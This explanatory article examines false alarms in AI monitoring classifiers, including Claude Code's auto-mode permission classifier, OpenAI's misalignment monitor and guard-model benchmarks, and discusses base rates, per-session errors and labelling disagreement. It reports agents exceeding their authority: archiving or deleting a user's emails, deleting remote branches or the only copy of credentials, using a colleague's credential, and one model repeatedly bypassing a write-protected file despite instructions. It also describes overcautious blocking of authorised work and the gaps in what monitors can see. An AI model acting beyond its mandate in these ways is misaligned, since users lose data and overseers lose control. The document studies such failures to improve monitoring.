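# False alarms on harmless AI behaviour: monitoring classifiers with narrow or outdated training references

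## What monitoring classifiers do and how false alarms are counted

A monitoring classifier is an automated system that examines what an AI system writes, does or computes internally and decides whether to flag it. AI companies run them on chatbots and on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A flag can block an action, pass a request to a weaker model, stop a conversation or bring in a human reviewer. A flag does not establish that the item was harmful, and it counts as a false positive, or false alarm, if the item was harmless and within what the user had authorised.

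Every classifier depends on a reference set, meaning the examples, written rules or record of normal behaviour that its developers used to train, prompt or calibrate it. A small, lopsided or old set leaves out much harmless behaviour, which the classifier can then flag simply because it is unfamiliar. How serious the problem looks depends heavily on how one counts the false alarms.

### One command, from proposal to flag

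A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug and apply the same fix to a companion library in another of her company's repositories. The agent edits the files and then proposes a `git push`, the command that sends finished changes to a shared repository. A person approves each such command in manual mode, while a classifier does so in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode has become the default for users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

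According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project pass without a check, while most shell commands go to the classifier, which is itself a language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools, which makes it harder for a persuasive agent or a hostile web page to sway the decision. The check is a cascade, in which only commands that fail a quick first stage go on to a more careful second one. In the first stage, the model gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err towards blocking. In the second, the same model reasons before it decides.

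Whether the classifier allows the push depends on its destination. According to Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode, the classifier by default treats only the working directory and the current repository's configured remotes as trusted. It allows ordinary pushes to that repository but blocks pushes to the company's other repositories until someone adds them to a list of trusted infrastructure. The developer asked for the fix to reach the library but never mentioned a push, and such a general request does not count as explicit authorisation. The classifier therefore blocks a harmless command that she wanted. The guide lists pushes to a user's own repositories among the most common false positives.

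The developer may hardly notice the denial, because the session continues. The agent receives the denial as the result of its command, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and escalates to the human. If nobody is at the terminal, it ends the process. The developer can also open a list of recent denials and mark the push for a retry.

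Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with everything the model reads, so a file or search result can trigger a flag over words the user never typed. Depending on the subject, the system then reruns the request on a less capable model or blocks it. OpenAI has a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and that can stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may therefore finish before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action. Software built on OpenAI's API has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. In some ChatGPT cases, the user can read the findings and let the agent continue. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users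 that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake.

### What the classifier reads

Monitoring classifiers differ in how much of the AI's behaviour they read, which affects the mistakes they can make. Many read a prompt, a response, or both. The related-work survey in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, puts widely used guardrail models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard in this group. The checks on Opus 5 also belong in it.

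Auto mode's classifier evaluates proposed actions one at a time, using the session so far as context. It can therefore block an action before it runs, but its input omits some evidence that would clear an action. For example, if an agent proposes to cancel a job whose identifier the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the identifier up or invented it, because its input excludes the output of the lookup. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for resistance to planted instructions.

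Other monitors read a trajectory, the record of an agent's successive actions, tool calls and observations on a task. Some harm is visible only across several steps. In the error analysis of *TRACE* (2026), a method for monitoring long trajectories, most of the missed cases depended on a causal link between steps, such as information that ended up somewhere nobody had authorised. Words like "disarm" and "webshell" triggered the false alarms, in tasks that broke no rule. *PreAct-Bench* tests a harder variant, in which the monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the trajectory will end. It must detect a problem from steps that look acceptable individually, as the steps in most honest work also do.

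A last group of classifiers uses a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes its input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score. Probes can use information that never reaches the model's output. On *PreAct-Bench*, though, a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B did worse than Gemma3-27B, a smaller model that the researchers simply prompted to read the steps.

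### What it compares behaviour with

The most familiar reference set is a collection of examples, labelled harmful or benign, used to train the classifier. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 153,581 such examples to train a small open model to detect AI misbehaviour. The learned rule exists only in the classifier's parameters, so nobody can inspect them to find which harmless cases the rule fails to cover.

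Auto mode works from a written policy instead. Its prompt contains a fixed procedure, more than twenty default rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and a description of the environment that the user can edit. Anyone can inspect these rules, and editing one can change whether a command is flagged without any retraining. For example, the first published version listed direct pushes to a project's main branch as something to block, but the current guide allows pushes to any branch of the working repository, including the default branch.

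A classifier can also combine the two forms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content the Fable 5 model's biology classifier should allow and which it should safeguard. Anthropic's staff rewrote those rules, built new training data from them, and retrained the classifier on that data.

A reference set can also contain only normal behaviour. Computer security has used this design, called anomaly detection, for decades. The system learns what a user or program usually does and treats departures as suspect. In one experiment from the 1990s, researchers took short sequences of the calls that ordinary programs make to the operating system, trained detectors on part of that record, and measured false alarms on the rest. Such a classifier, called a novelty detector, needs no list of known attacks, so it may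 catch new ones. It will also necessarily flag harmless behaviour that is missing from its record.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Whatever the design, a yes-or-no decision on an item that is in truth either harmful or benign has four possible outcomes. A flag on a harmful item is a true positive (TP) and a flag on a benign one a false positive (FP). Letting a benign item pass is a true negative (TN); letting a harmful one pass is a false negative (FN), or miss. Three ratios summarise the counts:

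false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

miss rate = FN / (FN + TP)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. People often confuse these measures, which can change a figure by a factor of a hundred. For example, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors fell on safe trajectories, and describes this as a high false-positive rate. Because the denominator is the number of alarms, the figure is one minus the precision and does not measure how likely a safe trajectory is to set off an alarm.

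Most classifiers produce a score and flag anything that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate. Plotting the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Every classifier's curve runs from the point where it flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are one. A better classifier's curve rises faster in between, but choosing a point on the curve means deciding which error one would rather make. Anthropic made that decision openly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It set the boundary to include a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign, because it judged a miss in that field potentially catastrophic.

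The trade-off appears across models as well as along a single curve. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 items, half showing misbehaviour and half showing benign behaviour on the same tasks, and found a consistent tension between catching misbehaviour and avoiding false alarms.

A single summary score can hide that tension. *PreAct-Bench* grades monitors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. On a test set that is half harmful, a monitor that flags everything has a false-positive rate of 100%, but its precision of 0.5 and detection rate of 1 still give it an F1 of 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model in the benchmark, gets this same score in all five subject areas, while the specialised guardrail models average between 0.175 and 0.261.

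Calculating any of these ratios requires items whose true status is known. In live use, an operator mostly sees how often the classifier blocks or allows items. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production system for screening agents, cautions that these rates are not estimates of either error. But if harmful items are far rarer than flags, nearly everything the classifier flags must be benign, so the overall flag rate is close to the false-positive rate, though it gives no information about how many harmful items the classifier misses.

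### Why most alarms can be false when few benign actions are flagged

Precision depends on something that is no property of the classifier: the base rate, the share of all monitored items that are harmful. The link is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag:

P(harmful | flag) = P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flag)

Flags come from two sources, harmful items that the classifier catches and benign items that it gets wrong. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-positive rate. The left-hand side is the precision, and the rule becomes

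precision = (1 − m)b / [(1 − m)b + f(1 − b)]

For auto mode, Anthropic measured a false positive rate (f) of 0.4% on its own employees' tool calls and a miss rate (m) of 17% on a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If 100 of a million actions were harmful, a number chosen purely for illustration, the classifier would catch 83 and miss 17. It would also flag 0.4% of the 999,900 benign actions, or about 4,000. Only 83 of about 4,083 flags would then be correct, a precision of roughly 2%, even though the classifier treats 99.6% of benign actions correctly.

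Overall accuracy is no help here. This classifier gets 99.6% of the million actions right, while one that never flagged anything would get 99.99% right and catch no harm at all. Holding the error rates fixed and changing only the assumed base rate gives very different precision:

| Harmful actions per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
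| 1,000 | 830 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | about 3,960 | 68% |
| 500,000 | 415,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% |

The last row corresponds to a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Precision measured on such a benchmark is almost useless for estimating precision in use.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go astray, calculates precision at a less favourable base rate, with rogue behaviour making up 8.1% of its test set. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, catches 95.4% of rogue cases with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of about 60%. A monitor based on fixed patterns detects 86% of rogue cases but also flags 78% of benign ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct. *StepShield* presents 8.1% as realistic. That may suit some settings, but if one action in 10,000 were harmful, even the better monitor's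 precision would be below 0.2%.

### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to systems that watch computer logs for break-ins, asking what it would take for them to be useful. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. He illustrates it with a test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

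He then imagined a modest installation, with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, and each touches about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of two intrusions per 100,000 events. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only about 2% of alarms are real.

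Axelsson concluded from this that such a system is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. The same is true of the auto mode figures. In the million-action example, cutting the miss rate from 17% to zero would raise precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half the alarms to be real with the miss rate unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008%, or one benign action in 12,000.

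In the second half of his argument, he assumed a single security officer with other duties and drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. A hundred alarms a day might be few enough to investigate, but the officer would still learn to ignore them.

In the published evaluations that Axelsson collected, the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed. Some systems that relied on signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, though he left open how well those results would hold in real use. In the largest evaluation, which Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection fell sharply on attacks the systems had not seen before, but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that the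 testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, and so had not tested the detectors on a situation that was "novel, but benign". He could not obtain the data to check.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rates were subjective, and any figure of 100 harmful actions in a million is subjective too. Calculating precision from the two error rates requires an estimate of how often the monitored system does harm. Alternatively, people can review a sample of the flagged items and count how many were harmful. How well Axelsson's argument applies to AI agents also depends on who receives the flag. In his scenario, an officer reads every alarm. In auto mode, most flags go to the agent, and Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to a single retry. At 2% precision, that would mean about 4,000 retries in a million actions, which a company might well tolerate. His argument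 matters much more where each flag stops a conversation until a person has looked at it.

### How errors add up over a session

A rate per action also understates how often a user encounters false alarms in a day's work, because the classifier may check hundreds of actions when an agent works on a long task. If each benign action has a probability f of setting off a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n benign actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.4%, that chance is 18% over 50 actions, 55% over 200 and 98% over 1,000.

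However, the errors are often not independent. A classifier that lacks context will lack it every time the same question comes up, so Anthropic's guide treats repeated denials for one destination as a sign of missing context. An agent that retries after a denial is likely to propose something similar. On Opus 5, a user who switches back after a fallback may trigger the same safeguard again because the original request is still in the conversation.

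False alarms can be concentrated on a few users without changing the average false-positive rate, which is the figure companies publish. For example, if one developer in twenty works with a destination the classifier does not trust, and the classifier flags 8% of that developer's benign actions and none of anyone else's, the average rate is still 0.4%. Only 5% of 200-action sessions would contain a false alarm, compared with 55% if errors were independent, but those sessions would average sixteen each. Three flags in a row, enough to halt Claude Code, would occur in about one session in 80,000 if errors were independent, but in roughly one in eleven of the affected developer's sessions.

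For this reason, some researchers count errors per session. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives each conversation the highest score it reaches at any turn, sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 90% of the risky conversations in a validation set, and reports the share of harmless conversations that ever cross it. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) define a false alarm the same way for monitors that predict whether an agent will fail at its task. They point out that checking after every step makes false alarms more likely, and that multiplying per-step rates doesn't give the correct rate for a whole trajectory because successive scores are generally not independent. They take a calibration set of successful trajectories, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold high enough that few such trajectories would reach it. To keep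 the false-alarm rate per trajectory at or below 5%, with 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 59 successful examples. The guarantee holds only for new trajectories from the same distribution as the calibration set.

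## What makes a flagged action harmless

Counting false alarms requires deciding which flagged actions were benign, meaning both harmless and authorised. Monitors also respond to whether an action breaks a written rule and whether it departs from usual behaviour. Harm, rule-breaking, lack of authorisation and rarity often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

### Harm, rules, authorisation and rarity

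An action can be harmful even though the user asked for it. The benchmark *SEAM* (2026) contains ordinary requests whose result harms the person who made them. Neither the instruction nor any screen the agent sees looks harmful on its own, and the harm is visible only when a fact about the person is combined with a fact about the object. For example, an agent might order a dish containing an ingredient the user is allergic to, when the allergy is recorded only in another application. The order breaks no rule and looks normal. Each task has a twin in which one fact about the object differs and the same action is safe, so a monitor that flagged every such order would be wrong half the time.

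An action can also break a rule without doing damage. A company may forbid direct pushes to a project's main branch so that a colleague reviews every change. If a developer tells the agent to push a corrected typo there anyway, the push follows her instructions and harms nobody. A flag would still be correct, because the company's rule limits what she can authorize the agent to do.

An action can match one of the classifier's block rules and still be harmless. The rules are the developers' estimate of which actions tend to be dangerous, and Anthropic supplies exceptions for benign actions that match a rule, such as installing packages that the project already lists. If a match were enough to make an action harmful, an overbroad rule could never cause a false alarm, and Anthropic's early block on almost all biology queries to Fable 5 would have had hardly any false positives.

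Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe an action whose only fault is that nobody authorised it. A user asks an agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent advises her but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. She loses nothing of value. Zhang and colleagues appeal to the law of agency, under which someone acting for another must stay within the authority granted, whether or not a breach causes harm. They turned 44 documented cases of this kind into 286 tasks and found that agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often when overstepping did no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). A label based on damage alone would count all the harmless oversteps as benign.

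Rarity alone is the least troubling of the four. An agent that has to open an old accounting file may run a conversion program that nobody in the company has used for ten years. A novelty detector might flag the command, but rarity is weak evidence of harm.

Researchers combine these properties in different ways, so a single action can receive opposite labels. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. Archiving the emails meets that definition but not the one in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which also requires a consequential harm. Labellers following the guide in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) would probably accept the archiving too, because they should prefer the label "aligned" for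 any action that could plausibly support the user's objective. By contrast, Anthropic says that auto mode's policy treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

### Hard cases

In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. Local branches are on the developer's machine, and remote branches are on a shared server. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its classifier to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. But a user who did mean the remote ones, and no longer needed them, would call the same block a false alarm. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases,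 because the request and the command are identical and it can't observe what the user intended.

"Clean up the PR" is harder still to judge. Tidying a pull request (PR), a set of changes awaiting review, often means combining many small commits into a few. This rewrites the branch's history, so the agent has to force-push, which overwrites the version on the server. Anthropic counts it as a miss when the classifier allows such a command, because the user never mentioned a force-push. A developer who tidies her pull requests this way every week might reply that the request implied it. If she works on the branch alone, nobody loses anything, but a colleague who has added commits to it may lose them, and the conversation doesn't show which is the case.

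An authorised security test can use exactly the same commands as a real attack. For example, a developer may ask an agent to attack her own company's test website to find its weaknesses. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the safety of any agent's action depends on whether it stays within the authority the user granted, which the text of the command does not show. They conclude that training cannot make a model safe in this sense.

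That conclusion holds only if the model can't see the grant of permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplied that information and placed each of 50 operations, such as a refund, in four contexts, two that permitted it and two that did not. Given the policy and the evidence of permission, two of the eight monitors judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which checks content against a fixed list of harm categories, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. So a monitor can judge authorisation when it has the evidence, but the only evidence of a website owner's permission may be her own claim in the chat, which an attacker could also type.

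A forbidden action can also turn out well. In one scenario from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), the server rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's valid one lay in a nearby file. An agent that uses the colleague's credential completes the push the user wanted, perhaps without any damage, but it acts under someone else's identity. In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a write-protected file. Even after the researchers added a written instruction not to bypass the protection, Moonshot's Kimi K3 kept bypassing it, while the two other models stopped entirely. A judge model gave separate scores for how far each agent had exceeded its mandate and how serious the consequences were.

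A flag on an action outside the user's request is correct even if the action does no harm. A classifier that checks actions in advance can't know the outcome, and labelling by outcome would make the same decision right or wrong by luck. Qu and colleagues asked four coding agents to tidy a folder, and three deleted an old configuration file that held the only copy of some live credentials. If a second copy had existed, nothing would have been lost, but the deletion would have been just as far outside the request.

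The label can also depend on how much of the task the labeller considers. *ANCHOR* (2026), an audit of command-line agents, sorted the actions agents took when they did not refuse a request into 222 categories of inherently harmful action and 788 categories of benign action that facilitated harm. Someone who judged each action on its own would label everything in the second group as harmless.

### AmPermBench: a test built from ambiguous requests

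Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built a benchmark called AmPermBench and ran Claude Code's auto mode on it. It has 128 prompts in which the user's general intent is clear but the scope, risk or blast radius (how many things an action could affect) is not. The prompts cover four maintenance jobs: deleting stale branches, cancelling stale computing jobs, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stale stored files.

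For each job, the researchers wrote 32 prompts by varying three features. Specificity has four levels, from an explicit command to a remark that a job "could use attention". Blast radius also has four levels, from one named target to a wide range of targets that the user no longer calls "my". Risk has two levels, for example a development queue and a production queue.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts in isolated containers and attempted 253 actions that would change something. For each prompt, the researchers used a fixed list, called an oracle, of the targets the user had authorised and those the agent had to leave alone. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list. An action counted as a false positive if auto mode blocked it and it touched only authorised targets.

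| Safe actions | Blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| Those the classifier read | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| Low-risk settings | 6 of 65 | 9.2% |
| High-risk settings | 16 of 46 | 34.8% |
| Service restarts | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |

The other 42 safe actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checked. For service restarts, Ji and colleagues report 29.5%, but they divide the 13 false positives by all 44 restart actions, including the unsafe ones. The agent also retried blocked restarts, and each retry added to the count. Auto mode also let most of the unauthorised actions through.

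These rates are far above the 0.4% that Anthropic measured, but the two workloads were very different. Anthropic sampled its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They also tested one model, once per prompt, on simulated systems, with the version of auto mode current in April 2026.

Ji and colleagues call their labels objective because a mechanical rule produces them, but people chose that rule, and it assumes one reading of each request. When a user remarks that a job could use attention, the oracle treats the remark as permission to cancel the job. Under auto mode's policy, "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction, and an agent exceeds its authorisation if it works out for itself which job the user meant. Some of the 22 false positives may therefore be blocks that Anthropic intended.

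### Whether a cautious block is an error

One could defend those blocks as correct decisions given the information the classifier had. Deleting a remote branch is hard to undo, while a needless block usually leads to just one retry. Suppose an unwanted deletion is 20 times as bad as a needless block, and let p be the probability that the user did not want the deletion. Blocking then does less expected harm whenever 20p > 1 − p, which is when p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

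Some evidence also suggests that checking with the user prevents oversteps. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped 14.0% of the time when they consulted the user before completing the task and 21.6% of the time when they did not, although agents may have chosen to ask on different kinds of task. Qu and colleagues found overstep rates between 0.2% and 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and between 5.4% and 27.7% for three products that are more permissive.

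These blocks should still count as false positives. When p is just above 5%, about 19 in 20 of them stop a deletion the user wanted. Caution may justify all 20 blocks, but the 19 wanted deletions were still authorised. If cautious blocks counted as correct, a classifier could block every ambiguous request without adding a false positive. Ambiguous requests are common because, as Qu and colleagues point out, users rarely list what is off-limits.

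Jing and colleagues asked the same small model for its verdicts in two formats. It let through none of the 80 forbidden operations in either format, so the two formats score the same on prevented harm. But it allowed 71 of the 80 permitted operations with one format and only ten with the other, mostly because the system treated malformed answers as blocks. Jing and colleagues also warn that users who meet repeated false denials may switch the monitor off or grant the agent broader permissions.

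It seems better to ask whether the user would have agreed to the action if the agent had described it beforehand. If she would have, and the action would have done no harm, the block is a false positive. Whether to accept such false positives is a separate question about where to set the threshold. A flag that only calls for review, as OpenAI describes its pauses, may disrupt the user less than a refusal, but it is a false positive under the same conditions. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest requesting confirmation for authorised operations in high-risk settings instead of denying them outright.

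### When labellers disagree

In practice, labellers usually have to guess what the user would have said, and they do not all guess alike. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

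The three security experts who labelled the 200 contexts for Jing and colleagues all agreed on 186, for a score of 0.91 on a version of kappa for several labellers. They had the policy and the evidence of permission, but still wrote notes on interpretation for 67 contexts. For AmPermBench, a person checked 50 of the judge model's verdicts and agreed with 44, a kappa of 0.82. Qu and colleagues had 50 of their own items labelled again and got a kappa of 0.73.

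Broader judgements of safety may be less stable. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety judgements. The researchers expected people to disagree more than the models did.

Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which better labelling can reduce. The rest reflects real differences in interpretation, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats as a separate component. A study of hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), found such differences on posts at the border between hateful and merely offensive. Of the pairs of labellers who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted largely the same words, so they had apparently noticed the same evidence but judged it differently. Training on the majority label, the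 full spread of labels, or each labeller separately all failed to recover accuracy on the border cases. Two reviewers of a force-push could likewise both see the danger and the request, but only one might accept the request as consent.

Disagreement limits the accuracy that anyone can measure. According to *Why2Speak* (2026), an automatic labeller cannot be more reliable than the scheme it applies. If the reference labels are wrong on 10% of items, a classifier that is always right will appear 90% accurate, and one that copies the labellers' mistakes will score higher.

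Low false-positive rates are especially sensitive to how reviewers judge flagged actions. Anthropic's 0.4% rate comes from 10,000 tool calls, so it represents about 40 blocked calls. Anthropic does not say how it decided that these were false alarms. If a second reviewer judged 20 of the blocks to be correct, the rate would fall by half, even though the two reviewers would agree on 99.8% of the calls.

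The judge model that Lim and Neo used marks a verdict as a tough call when the action is close to the limit of what the user authorised. Developers could mark tough calls too and publish their false-positive rate with and without them, to show how much of the rate depends on contested labels.

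## Reference sets that cover too little harmless behaviour

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, a classifier can flag harmless behaviour because its training data included too few kinds of harmless behaviour. A developer building a classifier for dangerous biology will collect the dangerous requests carefully, but may fill the rest of the data with whatever harmless conversations are available. Few of those will come from a nurse asking about a toxin or a vaccine researcher asking how to grow a virus.

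### How a classifier learns vocabulary

Suppose a developer trains a classifier for cyberattacks on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones from general conversation. The word "exploit" occurs in 300 of the harmful requests and three of the harmless ones, so 99% of the requests that contain it are harmful. Training rewards any feature that separates the two sets, so the classifier can rely on the word. This training does little to teach it the harder distinction between breaking into someone else's system and repairing one's own.

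The developer then installs the classifier at a security company, where one request in 1,000 is harmful and the word appears in 30% of both harmful and harmless requests. A request that contains the word has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the same as any other, but a classifier that relied on the word alone would put the chance at 99%. Real classifiers combine many features, some of which may correct the error. But attackers and defenders share most of their vocabulary, so words such as "payload" and "privilege" tend to push the score in the same direction.

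Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means the classifier relies on a feature that accompanies harm in the training data but doesn't make a request harmful. A probe on a model's activations can learn the same shortcut, because developers also train it on labelled examples. Testing on held-out examples from the same collection won't expose the shortcut, because it works on them too. Testing on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, would expose it. If the developer added 300 harmless requests containing "exploit" to the training data, only about half the requests with that word would be harmful, so the classifier would have to use other evidence.

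Synthetic data can make the shortcut more likely. Developers often ask a language model to write training examples, and it may produce textbook attacks for the harmful half and recipes and travel plans for the harmless half. The halves then differ in topic as well as in harm, so the classifier can tell them apart by topic alone. Developers can ask for harmless requests that sound dangerous, but they have to know which harmless activities sound dangerous, and someone unfamiliar with toxicology may not think to ask for a toxicologist's questions.

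Prompted monitors have a similar weakness. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) suggests that two guardrail systems may have been reacting to harmful-seeming words. The paper's judge model correctly classified as harmless only 42% of one set of harmless prompts in an unusual format and 58% of another.

Researchers have studied this kind of oversensitivity for several years, mostly in chat models that refuse too much. In a typical case, a model refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a process on her computer. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, lists two benchmarks for this problem, XSTest and OR-Bench. Young points out that earlier safety evaluations mostly tested chat models rather than the separate classifiers that guard them.

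### Missing professions and languages

A general collection of conversations includes few from pathologists, locksmiths, crime novelists or penetration testers (people whom companies pay to attack their systems). People in these jobs use alarming words every day for harmless purposes, so a classifier that has learned to associate those words with harm will flag these users far more often than others.

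Guard models' performance varies widely from one field to another. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 of them across eight domains and found that each was strong in different ones. Llama Guard 4 had F1 scores ranging from 5.3 to 83.5 out of 100, and where it scored lowest, it caught only 3.8% of the harmful items. These results show that doing well in one field does not mean a model will do well in another, but F1 and detection rates do not show how often harmless requests from each profession set off an alarm.

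Young cites evidence that guard models perform worse on non-English text, though his own test used only English prompts. Worse performance could mean more misses, more false alarms or both. Attackers sometimes translate a request into a less common language to get around a model's safeguards. A developer who responds by adding Welsh attacks to the training data, but no Welsh recipes or homework questions, can teach the classifier to treat Welsh itself as a sign of an attack.

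### A group hidden in a low average

Just as a low average can conceal a few developers whom auto mode keeps blocking, it can conceal a whole profession. Suppose that 99% of harmless requests come from general users, for whom the false-positive rate is 0.1%, and 1% come from biologists, for whom it is 20%. The average is then

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%

A developer could truthfully report a false alarm rate of 0.3% if general users sent 990,000 harmless requests and got 990 false alarms, while biologists sent 10,000 and got 2,000. Two thirds of the false alarms would fall on biologists, who sent 1% of the requests. At 20 harmless requests a day, a general user would get a false alarm about once every 50 days, and a biologist would get about four a day.

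If the developer's test data leave out biologists just as the training data did, the measured false alarm rate will be 0.1%, and the problem won't appear. Even a random sample of real traffic may not reveal it. A sample of 1,000 harmless requests would contain about ten from biologists and produce on average three false alarms, two of them on biologists' requests, which is too few to show a pattern. Reading 100 false alarms would work much better, because about 67 of them would concern biology.

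The same arithmetic affects which repairs look worthwhile. Halving the rate for general users would cut the average by a sixth, while halving it for biologists would cut it by a third. But some difference between the groups may be justified, because people who want to misuse biology will often sound like biologists, and a classifier may have to be stricter with anyone who does in order to catch them. Whether 20% is too high depends on how much harm the extra flags prevent, which the average doesn't show either.

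### When narrow training causes misses instead

A narrow reference set can cause missed detections as well as false alarms. The classifier is likely to flag an unfamiliar harmless request that resembles its harmful examples, and to pass an unfamiliar harmful request that resembles its harmless ones. Several striking results about guard models on new material mostly involve missed harmful requests.

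Young tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy across all the prompts, 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones, a difference of 57.2 percentage points.

Nearly all the added errors were harmful prompts that the model let through. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful and only ten harmless. An accuracy of 33.8% means the model got about 49 right and 96 wrong, so even if it flagged all ten harmless prompts, at least 86 of its errors were misses. The result therefore gives almost no information about false alarms on unfamiliar material. Qwen3Guard-8B was wrong on 8.8% of the 510 harmless prompts in the full test, which were mostly ordinary conversations.

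Young suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that he can't prove it. The new prompts might simply be harder, since he wrote them to hide bad intentions behind professional language. Some of his labels are also debatable. In one printed example, a user asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (attacks that trick people rather than machines). In another, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a vendor database. Many honest people ask such questions. If a developer responded to Young's results by adding these prompts to the training data as harmful, the classifier would miss fewer prompts labelled harmful, but it would probably start flagging security staff and suppliers.

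Changes of format can have the same effect as changes of topic. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the prompts that guard models judged, as many AI products do when they look something up before answering. The extra text changed between 3% and 24% of the verdicts, depending on the guard model. On average, 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the miss rate rose.

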